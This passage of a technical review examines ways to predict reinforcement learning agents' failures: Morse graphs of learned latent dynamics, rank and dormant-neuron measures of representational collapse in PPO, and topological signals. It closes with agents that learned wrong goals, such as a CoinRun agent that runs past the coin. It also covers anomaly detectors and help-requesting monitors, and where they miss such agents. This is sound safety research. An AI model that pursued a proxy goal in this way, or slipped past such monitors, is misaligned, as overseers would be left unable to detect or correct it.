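The graph measures in the previous section use an agent's moves but don't capture where those moves finally lead, and a point cloud leaves out the moves. Suppose a corridor of five cells has a goal at one end and lava at the other. One agent always walks towards the goal and another towards the lava. If each agent starts from every cell, both visit the same five cells, so their point clouds are identical and only the direction of travel shows which agent will fail.

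### End states and the regions that lead to them

Once training ends and the policy stops changing, the agent and its environment form a dynamical system. Let φ(x) be the state that the system reaches from state x after a fixed time τ. This definition assumes that the policy doesn't choose actions at random. If the agent has a memory, x must include its contents, because otherwise the same x could lead to different states.

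An attractor is a set of states that the system settles into, such as a balanced pole or a repeating loop. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Two such regions meet at a boundary called a separatrix, where a tiny push can change which attractor the system reaches.

If a robot's attractors are standing up and lying on the floor, predicting failure means finding out which one its current state leads to. The prediction applies only to that robot's own policy, whereas a latent safety filter estimates whether any choice of actions could still prevent the failure.

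### Building a Morse graph

Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, find attractors and their regions without a formula for either the robot or its controller. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into a grid of cells.
2. Simulate the system for time τ from the corners of each cell, and draw an arrow from the cell to every cell it might reach.
3. Merge any cells that can all reach one another into a single node.
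4. Keep only the nodes that can return to themselves. These nodes form the Morse graph, with arrows showing which can reach which.

Nodes with no path to any other node contain the attractors. A cell belongs to an attractor's region if every path from it leads to that attractor.

*MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a system that has two attractors. In one dimension, the system is φ(x) = arctan(4x) for x between −3 and 3. Positive starting values settle near 1.39, negative ones settle near −1.39, and 0 stays fixed. Dividing the interval into five equal cells gives the following arrows.

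| Cell | Range of x | Range after one step | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −3 to −1.8 | −1.49 to −1.43 | b |
| b | −1.8 to −0.6 | −1.43 to −1.18 | b |
| c | −0.6 to 0.6 | −1.18 to 1.18 | b, c, d |
| d | 0.6 to 1.8 | 1.18 to 1.43 | d |
| e | 1.8 to 3 | 1.43 to 1.49 | d |

No two cells can each reach the other, so no cells merge into a single node. The Morse graph leaves out a and e because the system never returns to them. Its three nodes are b, c and d, with arrows from c to b and from c to d. States in a and b end up at the negative attractor, and states in d and e at the positive one. States in c may end up at either, because c contains the separatrix.

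For a real robot, the method has data only on where the corners of a cell land, so it adds a safety margin. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which φ can stretch the distance between two states, and let d be the diameter of a cell. Every state in the cell is within d/2 of a corner, so it lands within Ld/2 of where that corner lands. The method draws arrows to all cells within that distance. This gives an outer approximation, which includes every possible move and perhaps some impossible ones. Vieira and colleagues prove that if all paths from a cell lead to a single attractor's node, every state in that cell actually reaches that node.

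The margin can also merge separate attractors. In the example, φ stretches distances fourfold near 0, so L is 4 and the margin for five cells is 2.4, which merges all five into one node. The two attractors appear separately only with 21 or more equal cells. The grid was also too coarse for one car controller in *Morse Graphs*, where the method returned a single attractor covering 74% of the state space, a result that isn't wrong but is of little use.

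### The pendulum results

In the best-known test, a controller tries to balance a pendulum upright. The true state space has two dimensions, angle and speed, and the controller succeeds from about 39% of it. A Morse graph with 65,536 cells found 97.49% of this region using 6.6 million simulation steps. A Lyapunov neural network, which learns a function that decreases along every path to the goal, found 97.54% but needed 667.1 million steps. For a second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, the Morse graph found 98.5% of the region and the Lyapunov network found 30%.

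Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees*, reduced the amount of simulation further. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and built the Morse graph from its predictions. This version needed only 120,000 steps, but it found 91% of the region. (A summary table in *MORALS* lists 97% accuracy next to 120,000 steps, which combines the accuracy of one version with the cost of the other.)

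The Gaussian process also introduced dangerous errors, at first wrongly placing 2% of the pendulum's state space in the successful region. Adding 900 samples inside the region and along its boundary removed these errors. On a lunar lander, the wrongly included share was between 1% and 22%. The lander's goal is to touch down at zero speed with any amount of fuel left, which is not an attractor of the system. Many reinforcement learning tasks have the same difficulty, because the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal.

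### Moving the grid into a learned latent space

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A humanoid robot in *MORALS* has a 67-dimensional state, so even two cells per dimension would give about 10²⁰ cells. Vieira and colleagues therefore build the grid in a latent space, usually with two dimensions. They train three networks on recorded trajectories:

- The encoder turns a state x into a latent vector.
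- The decoder turns the latent vector back into a state.
- The latent dynamics network predicts the latent vector of x′, the state that follows x after time τ.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, averaged over the recorded pairs:

L₁ = ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖²
L₂ = ‖x′ − dec(enc(x′))‖²
L₃ = ‖dyn(enc(x)) − enc(x′)‖².

L₁ and L₂ keep enough information in the latent vector to reconstruct the state. L₃ makes a step in the latent space match a step of the real system. An optional fourth loss uses labels to push the final states of successful and failed runs apart. This loss did not help much, and it lowered the share of successful starts that the method recognised from 85% to 59% for the pendulum and from 91% to 76% for the humanoid.

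The method then builds a Morse graph from the latent dynamics, using only cells that contain recorded data and their immediate neighbours. The graph doesn't show which attractor is the desired one, so labels are essential. Vieira and colleagues label attractors that contain the final states of successful runs as success nodes, nodes from which the system may reach those attractors as undecided, and all other nodes as failure. Of the 12 nodes for the humanoid trying to stand up, one was success, four were undecided and seven were failure.

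The latent space belongs to these separately trained networks. The method never uses the hidden activations of the robot's policy, so the policy can be a black box.

### How many failures does it catch?

The main results are below. Precision is the share of starts placed in the success region that succeed, and recall is the share of successful starts that the method places there. The robot hand's data came from real hardware.

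| System | State dimensions | Starts that succeed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% |
| Pole on a cart | 5 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube | 96 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |

For the pendulum and the cart, precision is far above the success rate, so the method clearly separates good starts from bad ones. The humanoid result is much weaker. When Vieira and colleagues used three latent dimensions, the method put the entire valid latent space in the success region, and precision was 89%. About 89% of the test starts must therefore succeed, so the usual two-dimensional version is only two percentage points more precise than predicting success for every start.

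Among 1,000 such starts, 890 would succeed and 110 would fail. With precision and recall both at 91%, the method would place about 810 of the successes and 80 of the failures in the success region. It would miss nearly three quarters of the failures, which would make it a poor alarm. The 110 starts outside that region would include about 30 failures, a rate of 27% compared with 11% overall, so the latent map contains some information about failure.

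The comparison is easier on harder versions of the tasks, where the controllers succeed from 50–65% of starts. For a humanoid with limited speed, precision was 78% and recall 96%, so the method missed between a quarter and a half of the failures. For a hand that had to lift the cube, precision was 65% and recall 100%, which could also have been achieved by calling every start a success.

A larger safety margin catches more failures but also leaves out more successful starts. Doubling L for the original humanoid raised precision only to 92% and lowered recall to 56%. By the same arithmetic, the method would then miss about 40% of the failures and leave out nearly half of the successful starts.

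*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to images. A single image doesn't show speed, so the encoder takes a short sequence of black-and-white silhouettes. With three latent dimensions, precision on the humanoid was 100%, meaning that no failing start in the validation data ended up in the success region, and recall was 73%. With two dimensions, recall was only 38%. Adding noise to the images reduced the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.84 to 0.30 in three dimensions.

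*V-MORALS* relies more on labels. One of its losses pulls the latent vectors of successful runs together, does the same for failed runs, and pushes the two groups apart. Some of the separation may therefore come from this supervision and not from the dynamics. Comparing the method with an ordinary classifier, trained on the same labels to predict the outcome from the start of a run, would show how much the Morse graph adds, but neither *MORALS* nor *V-MORALS* includes that comparison.

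### When the learned dynamics are wrong

The guarantee for a Morse graph applies to the function used to build it. In *MORALS*, that function is the latent dynamics network, so the guarantee applies to the robot only if the network is accurate enough.

Small errors in a learned model can change where its dynamics end up. Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow (2025), in *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*, give an example in which f(x) is 0 up to x = ½, then rises as 2x − 1 and levels off at a height θ. If θ is 0.99, every starting point eventually reaches 0. If θ is 1.01, every starting point above 1 ends at 1.01. A model with errors no larger than 0.02 could therefore show a second attractor that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Gameiro and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate network recovers a chosen coarse description of the dynamics, but they can't say in general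 how accurate it must be.

A theorem in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition, checkable in principle, under which an attractor in the learned latent dynamics implies one in the real system. It applies to a latent region that the learned dynamics map strictly inside itself. The margin is the shortest distance from the region's image to the region's edge. In the arctan example, the region from 0.6 to 3 maps to the range from 1.18 to 1.49, so the margin is about 0.58. For each true state whose latent vector lies in the region, an analyst would compute the next latent vector in two ways, first by encoding the state and applying the learned dynamics, then by letting the real system move and encoding the new state. If the largest gap between the two results is smaller than the margin,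 the set of true states that encode into the region also contains an attractor.

The condition must hold for every such state, including those nobody recorded. Bailon and colleagues say that checking it is usually impossible or takes too much computation. In their model of a coral population with 13 age classes, the gaps they sampled exceeded the margins, but the graph still showed the two known stable outcomes. In another population model, the latent graph contained a third attractor that a direct computation had not found. This attractor disappeared when they used a coarser grid.

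The test on the Chafee–Infante equation, which describes a material separating into one of two stable patterns, shows the value of an undecided category. With three latent dimensions, the method assigned only 0.07% of starting states to the wrong pattern but left 40% undecided. With one dimension, it got 0.59% wrong and left 57% undecided. An alarm that leaves this many cases undecided could still be useful if someone can check them another way.

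More latent dimensions helped here, but the computation required for the grid limited Bailon and colleagues to three. *Data-driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning* (2025) replaces the regular cubes with far fewer pieces, whose shapes a network learns. Too few dimensions can force states with different futures into the same part of the latent space. In *MORALS*, reducing the pendulum's latent space from two dimensions to one lowered precision from 94% to 82%.

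A smooth model can also misrepresent abrupt decisions. In *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of genes that switch each other off at sharp thresholds. A Gaussian process smoothed over the thresholds and produced 19 recurrent sets, while the reference computation had nine. A model that allowed for switches recovered all nine. They also show that if the analyst knows a bound on the model's error, widening the margin by that amount can restore the guarantee for the true system.

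An agent that chooses among a few discrete actions can also switch abruptly, making opposite moves in two almost identical states. φ may then have no finite Lipschitz constant, and the usual margin doesn't apply. Making the policy continuous doesn't always solve this, because safely avoiding an obstacle can require a jump from one action to another, as Zou and colleagues showed.

### Would a wrong goal appear as a second attractor?

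A robot that falls over ends in a different kind of state from one that stands up, so it is natural to describe success and failure as two attractors. This description fits less naturally when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

Consider a mouse in an open 5×5 grid with cheese in one of the 25 cells. The true state consists of the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and the cheese doesn't move during an episode. Suppose each mouse stays put once it reaches its target. For any one position of the cheese, a mouse that seeks the cheese has a single attractor at the cheese, and a mouse that seeks the top-left corner has a single attractor at that corner. Over all 25 layouts, each mouse has 25 attractors, and the two Morse graphs are identical. The wrong goal shows up only in where the attractors are, since the corner-seeking mouse's attractor is away from the cheese in 24 of the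 25 layouts.

A single layout would have two attractors if the mouse's destination depended on where it started, for example if it went to the cheese when it started near the cheese and to the corner otherwise. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) looks for such competing attractors in trained policies and reports none for an agent that balances a pendulum. A mouse that always goes to the corner would also have none.

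*MORALS* would be especially poor evidence for a second goal, because Vieira and colleagues restarted every training run that yielded fewer than two attractors. That is reasonable for a robot already known to succeed from some starts and fail from others, but the number of attractors is then not an independent finding. The method also puts every undesired attractor in the same failure group, so it wouldn't distinguish a mouse that got stuck from one that went straight to the corner. And if the analyst labelled a run successful whenever the mouse reached the corner, pursuing the wrong goal would count as success.

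The recorded states matter even more than the labels. If the cheese is always in the corner, the runs can't distinguish the two mice, so any difference between their Morse graphs comes from chance in training the networks. The encoder can also discard the cheese's position, because the decoder can reconstruct a constant without that information. The latent model's prediction of what the mouse would do in a new layout would then be only a guess. *MORALS* excludes cells far from its data, which prevents some of these guesses but leaves the new layouts unexamined. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only one attractor when it lacks enough data near the boundary between success and failure.

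The analyst therefore has to run the agent in layouts outside its training distribution, where the possible goals lead to different places, and train the latent model on those runs too. Where those runs end may already reveal the wrong goal. The Morse graph could still show which untried starting positions are likely to lead to the same places and which have an uncertain outcome.

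## Can topological measures detect a collapsing representation?

A Morse graph describes a policy that has stopped changing. While an agent is still learning, its network can lose the ability to tell states apart, a failure called representational collapse. Researchers usually monitor this with measures from linear algebra, so a topological measure is worth computing only if it detects something those measures miss.

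### Rank and dormant neurons

Suppose we record the last hidden layer's activations in many states and write them as a matrix, where each row is one state's embedding and each column holds one neuron's activations. The matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how far the embeddings extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If only a few are large, the embeddings lie close to a flat subspace with few dimensions.

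The exact rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero, but slight noise makes all of them positive, so researchers use softer counts. The feature rank of Moalla and colleagues is the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_D²) > 0.99,

where D is the number of neurons. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give a common variant called effective rank, which uses the singular values instead of their squares. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, use the same name for

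exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ.

The exponent has the same formula as persistent entropy, with singular values in place of bar lengths. If one singular value is 10 and nine others are 1, the first two measures give 9 and 10 at the 99% threshold, and the third gives 5.7, so ranks from different papers are often not comparable. In the rest of this section, "effective rank" means the entropy version.

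A dormant neuron is one that is much less active than the rest of its layer. If aᵢ is the average absolute activation of neuron i over the recorded states, its score is

sᵢ = aᵢ / (average of a over the layer),

and the neuron is dormant if sᵢ is at or below a small threshold τ. Moalla and colleagues count dead neurons instead. For them, a ReLU neuron is dead if it outputs zero in every recorded state, and a tanh neuron is dead if its output has a standard deviation below 0.001. A tanh neuron stuck at 1 is therefore dead but not dormant.

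### How changing targets damage a network

In ordinary supervised learning, the correct answer for each input stays the same, but a reinforcement learning agent changes its own training data as it learns, because a better policy visits different states and collects more reward. A value network's targets also depend on its own estimates. If the target for a state is r + 0.99V(s′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state, the target changes whenever V(s′) changes.

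Klein and colleagues describe several ways such non-stationary targets can damage a network. A change of targets can push a ReLU neuron's input below zero in every state. The neuron then outputs zero everywhere and receives no gradient, so further training on those states can't revive it. When targets are large, the network tends to store their average in its weights instead of in a bias term, which stretches the embeddings along a few directions. The largest singular values outgrow the others, and the rank falls. A network damaged in these ways often learns new targets poorly, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

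Researchers don't yet know how much of the damage comes from changing targets and how much from changing inputs. According to the survey, dormant neurons appear even when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, which suggests that the targets matter more. Other researchers reply that new targets should, in theory, require changes only to the output layer.

### PPO agents that stop distinguishing states

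Moalla and colleagues chose PPO because it is popular and they could vary how non-stationary its training was. They also asked why PPO can fail suddenly when its limit on each policy change ought to prevent that. They trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds per setting and two activation functions for the robot tasks. To strengthen the effects of non-stationarity, they increased the number of times PPO reused each batch of experience.

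The policy network's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot task and activation function. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks, and reusing the data more often made the collapse happen sooner. In the collapsed policies mentioned earlier, every neuron in the last hidden layer was dead, so their output depended only on constant bias terms and they behaved the same way in every state. Their high entropy could be mistaken for healthy exploration, so the warning sign was the lack of variation between states.

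PPO's limit, called a trust region, stops rewarding an update once the probability of the chosen action in a state has changed by more than a set fraction. The limit applies to each state separately, but when the representation has collapsed, an update for one state can also change the policy in others. The following numbers illustrate a case that Moalla and colleagues analysed, with two states and one live neuron.

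Suppose the neuron's activation is 1 in state x and 2 in state y. The agent chooses between two actions, each with probability 0.5 in both states, and the limit is a 20% increase. Updates from x can raise the first action's probability there to 0.6. But the same weights also affect its probability in y, which rises to 0.69, an increase of 38%. PPO ignores further updates from y once the increase there passes 20%, but updates from x keep raising the probability in y.

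In the trained agents, the limit failed most severely when the rank was very low. When the rank was high, it had no significant correlation with how severely the limit failed. The team therefore claims a causal link mainly around the collapse, not throughout training. Its remedy, proximal feature optimization (PFO), penalises changes to the last hidden layer's inputs during each update. This raised the rank, reduced the number of dead neurons and prevented collapse in two of the games where it had been most severe.

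### What later studies changed

Work from 2026 weakens the case for using rank as a general measure of an agent's health. Tommaselli and colleagues trained walking robots with PPO and increased the number of passes over the same data from 5 to 10, the kind of change that had hastened collapse in the earlier study. Effective rank rose by 10% to 35% in all five network designs. The reward for a regular gait fell by up to 13% in four designs and rose slightly in the fifth. PFO raised the rank of one network from 70 to 110 but increased its reward by only about 1%.

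A very low rank can still be a warning. When the team removed the shortcut connections between layers from one network, its rank fell from 79 to 6.4 and its reward from 361 to 256. This comparison used a single training run of each version.

Rank and dormancy can also give conflicting results. In *PRIME* (2026), which trains teams of drones with a multi-agent form of PPO, the standard method had 40–45% dormant neurons and a feature rank of 9 to 10. The improved method had 10–18% dormant neurons but a lower rank of about 7. The paper suggests that noise from dormant neurons inflated the higher rank. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), effective rank put training methods in order on one sequence of image tasks but not on another.

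The measured rank also depends on which states are collected. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured a related rank, based on the network's gradients, for agents that moved between gridworld rooms of two sizes. This rank rose and fell as the room size changed, because the random walk used to collect states produced fewer distinct views in the larger room. An analyst could mistake that change for damage to the network.

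Other studies offer different explanations for PPO's failures. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changes. The policy adds random variation to its actions, and performance collapsed as the standard deviation of this variation shrank. When they made ordinary PPO follow the standard deviation values from a run with a successful remedy, it performed about as well as the remedy. This is strong evidence that the shrinking variation helped cause the collapse, and a cloud of state embeddings might not show that the variation is shrinking.

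Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, trained an agent on a series of increasingly hard game levels. It collapsed after the first level even when they perturbed its weights to refresh the network's capacity, and loosening PPO's limit on policy updates didn't help. Penalizing changes to the policy did help, and the researchers therefore attribute the collapse to poorly directed updates. The result counts against lost capacity as the explanation for every collapse, but it doesn't rule out damaged features, because they tested only one way of refreshing a network.

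### The same ring under rank and topology

The 16 border cells of the 5×5 gridworld show how rank and persistent homology differ. Each cell's two coordinates stand for the activations of two neurons. They are measured from the centre of the grid, so they run from −2 to 2. The table shows what happens when an encoder changes these embeddings. Its second row adds the nine inner cells for comparison.

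| Embeddings | Distinct vectors | Feature rank | Effective rank | Dormant neurons | Longest H1 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 16 cells | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Full grid of 25 cells | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 to 1.41 |
| Ring shrunk tenfold | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Ring with its left half folded onto its right | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Ring projected onto the x-axis | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
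| Ring moved 12 units along both axes | 16 | 1 | 1.35 | 0 | 1 to 4 |

The ring and the full grid have the same rank but very different loops. Shrinking the ring tenfold cuts the bar's length from 3 to 0.3 but doesn't change the rank, the dormancy scores or the ratio of the bar's death to its birth. The next layer could undo the shrinkage by multiplying its weights by ten, so the ratio is usually a better measure than the length of what the network can still distinguish.

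Folding is the case where topology helps most. The encoder merges seven pairs of cells and the loop disappears, but the singular values don't change, because replacing −2 with 2 leaves every squared value the same. The merger also shows up in H0, where seven bars now have zero length, but counting the distinct vectors would reveal it with less computation.

Projection removes an entire direction, so rank and topology both detect it. Projecting onto a diagonal instead, so that both neurons give the same output, would also lower the rank to 1 but leave neither neuron dormant. Rank is the clearer measure when the original representation had no large hole. For example, if an encoder flattens the full grid to a hundredth of its height, the rank falls from 2 to 1, while H1 loses only bars that were already short.

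The last row is a false alarm. The rank formulas don't subtract the average embedding, so moving the ring far from the origin creates one dominant direction even though the distances between embeddings stay the same. ReLU activations are never negative, so this could easily happen in an agent. Subtracting the average first restores the rank to 2.

### When merging states does no harm

A good encoder is meant to merge some states. Suppose an agent on the ring has to reach the top row. If both sides are safe, it should go up on either side, and folding the left half onto the right does no harm. If one cell on the right side is lava, the same fold can make the agent climb into it. An encoder that produces the same nine vectors in both cases gives the same rank and the same bars, so neither measure can show whether the merger is dangerous. To find out, an analyst would have to check whether the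 merged states call for different actions.

Moalla and colleagues found both helpful and harmful reductions in rank. When the policy and value networks shared their hidden layers, the policy's feature rank usually fell. In two games with frequent rewards, this coincided with fewer collapses and sometimes with higher scores. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, both rank and performance collapsed completely. The team says it is hard to distinguish a low rank that helps an agent generalise from one that makes it confuse states. On Atari, single-digit ranks seemed to be dangerous, but that threshold may depend on the number of actions available.

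### Topology measured during training

The most direct topological study of agents in training, by Muller and colleagues, analysed a graph of the network instead of a cloud of state embeddings. In this method, which Ballester and colleagues describe in their survey, each node is a neuron, and the strength of each link depends on the network's weights and on the activations produced by the current observation. The team computed the graph's Betti numbers up to dimension three at every time step and averaged them over four steps. The Betti number in dimension three counts higher-dimensional equivalents of hollow cavities.

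The Betti number in dimension three seemed to change when the agent changed its action, but the results for the other dimensions were inconclusive. Harder environments seemed to produce more higher-dimensional features during training. Among networks with similar numbers of neurons, those with higher Betti numbers at the end of training performed better.

This would fit the idea that a collapsing network loses topological structure, but simpler explanations need testing. Dead neurons have no active outgoing links, so a network with many of them has fewer ways to form cavities. Counting active neurons might therefore predict performance just as well. The link with actions is also weak evidence, because an agent's activations normally have to change before its preferred action can change.

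In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, Gogulapati (2026) made the kind of comparison that such results need, training classifiers to recognise clothing under three conditions: correct labels, labels shuffled once, and labels reshuffled on every pass through the data. There were 15 networks, three for each of five seeds, and networks with the same seed started from identical weights. Each point in the clouds was one neuron's vector of incoming weights. Gogulapati also analysed the clouds after scaling every vector to length 1, a sensible precaution because neural persistence had turned out to depend mostly on the variance of the weights.

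The figures below are for the third hidden layer. Total H1 persistence is averaged over training, while effective rank is measured at the end of training, after scaling.

| Labels | H1 persistence, original weights | H1 persistence, scaled to length 1 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.31 | 4.36 | 110.8 |
| Shuffled once | 0.11 | 2.74 | 119.1 |
| Reshuffled on every pass | 0.11 | 2.58 | 119.0 |

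Correct labels gave more persistent loops than either kind of shuffled label in all five seeds. The difference between labels shuffled once and labels that kept changing was small, and its direction varied between seeds. The loops therefore seem to reflect whether the labels were correct, not whether they were changing. But this pattern depends on the layer, since correct labels and labels shuffled once gave almost the same persistence in the fourth layer after scaling.

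None of the seven planned statistical tests was significant, but they are little evidence about whether an effect exists, because with five seeds the p-value could not have been below 0.0625 even before correction for multiple comparisons. The prediction test is more useful. Classifiers tried to identify each network's condition from its first five passes. The one using topological features was right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for one using ordinary measures such as distances, singular values, loss and gradient size, and 60% for one using both. The difference is one network out of 15, and each classifier learned from only 12 networks, so the test doesn't show a clear advantage for either topological features or ordinary measures.

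The networks trained on constantly changing labels ended with exactly 10% accuracy, the score a network would get by giving every image the same label. Yet their weights had a higher effective rank than those of the networks that worked. Weights can have a high effective rank even when a network's output is useless, so a test for representational collapse should examine activations as well.

### Poor performance is not the same as danger

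Moalla and colleagues measured their agents' scores, not the harm the agents caused. A collapsed agent that moves at random beside a lava cell has a one-in-four chance of stepping into it. If the cell is a wall instead, the agent wanders until time runs out, which is an acceptable failure. Its rank, dead neurons and embeddings could be identical in both cases.

Tommaselli and colleagues looked for a link with physical behaviour by measuring jitter, the rapid shaking of joints that can make a robot's motors vibrate. Across ten simulated policies, those whose actions responded to more independent directions in the observations tended to have less jitter (correlation −0.65). But the policies came from two families of network, and the correlations within the families were −0.10 and +0.40, so the overall correlation may reflect other differences between the families. Jitter is also at most a mild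 form of harm.

Healthy scores on these measures are not evidence of safety either, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can pass every test for collapse. If the goal object is the only thing the agent has failed to encode, its representation may lack just one or two directions out of 70, which a measure of the whole representation could easily miss.

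## Can topological measures detect that an agent has learned the wrong goal?

Researchers have trained many agents with known wrong goals. A few teams have examined the hidden layers of such agents, though not with topological tools, and their results limit what any measure of shape could find.

### Agents with known wrong goals

The standard test cases come from Langosco and colleagues, who modified games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels, the agent reached it reliably. When the team put the coin in random places, the agent usually went past it to the end of the level.

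Such an agent still collects many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained one the same way in *CoinRun*, and it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that only ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's success isn't evidence that it was heading for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found other agents that had learned the wrong goal in mazes. One, like the mouse in the earlier example, had learned to go to the top right corner instead of to the cheese. Another had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third task, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way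 to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

An agent's embeddings might vary with its distance from a place, such as a corner, or an object, such as a key. The CoinRun agent's goal seems to be neither a place nor an object. When the team let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, it did so all 114 times it got there and kept moving right. In a forum post about these experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues call "move right" a proxy in the space of actions, which matches no simple feature of the input. An agent can follow this proxy without representing any target, so there may be no cluster or loop for topological measures to detect.

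The value network had generalised differently from the policy network, and its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, before it passed through. The two networks shared their convolutional layers, so the same activations fed two outputs with different wrong goals. A shape computed from those activations couldn't show which output had which goal.

### What decides which goal an agent learns

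A small change in training can correct the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels, where the wrong goal can lead to a low score, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They used three gridworlds: the mouse maze described earlier, a maze where the cheese is usually on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests task.

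Ordinary training samples levels at random and maximises the average return. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so there is little pressure to correct it. The alternative is to choose levels by their regret,

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

which is the gap between the best possible return in level θ and the return of the current policy π. The maximum is over all policies π′. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so a program that replays high-regret levels will give it more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible.

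With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal unless levels that distinguish it from the right one made up about 10% of all levels in the corner and keys tasks, or 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%. The strongest method also made small edits to levels and calculated regret exactly, and its agents learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share above zero. When it estimated regret from the agent's own results instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys task.

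These agents could make a good test set for a topological measure. At a 1% share in the corner task, ordinary and regret-based training start from the same pool of mazes and the same network design but produce agents with different goals. An analyst could record both agents' embeddings on identical mazes and check whether the embeddings differ in shape. A difference might come from the training mazes rather than the goals, since regret-based methods change the mix of mazes an agent sees.

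The agents described so far each had either the right goal or a wrong one, but Brown and Young (2026) found graded preferences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in 8×8 mazes. Some agents had one stage of training and others had two, often with a different object in each stage. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been part of a training goal.

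For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

A score difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required consistency. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and preferences from the first stage could persist after the second.

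Brown and Young also predicted these preferences without looking inside the network. Their model simulates how ten numbers change over an agent's training, using 57 parameters that all the agents share. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it could predict the preferences of agents with two stages. A topological detector should have to beat this kind of prediction, because a developer usually knows an agent's training history. The detector might be most useful for agents with the same history but different random seeds, which Brown and Young didn't test.

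### An anomaly detector on the agent's own features

The closest experiment to a topological test measured distances in a CoinRun agent's hidden layer. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. At each step it could ask the expert to choose its action, and they compared several signals for deciding when it should ask.

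The agent's uncertainty about its next action was a poor signal of when to ask for help. The team tested five measures of uncertainty, including entropy. Asking for help based on any of them worked better than getting no help, but the agent made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin.

The team then used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to pack normal examples into a small sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. They fitted one version to raw images from the training levels and another to the activations of the agent's penultimate layer. The activation version did about as well as asking for help at random with a fixed probability. Its requests for help did not correlate with the coin appearing in the middle of the level.

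To see how much better a signal could be, the team trained two policies on the altered levels to request help. This is unrealistic for most applications because it requires access to the situations the agent will meet in deployment. Both policies did far better than all the other methods, and better than the expert playing alone. The table shows how often they asked for help.

| What the help policy received | Coin present | Coin absent |
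|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's hidden features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received images consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy that received the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, wherever the coin was. Asking there worked because the coin was often on a ledge, and the expert could guide the agent to the right landing place. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

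If they are right, topology can't help with those features. Let h(x) be the embedding of an image x, and let x′ be the same image without the coin. If h(x) = h(x′), then

f(h(x)) = f(h(x′))

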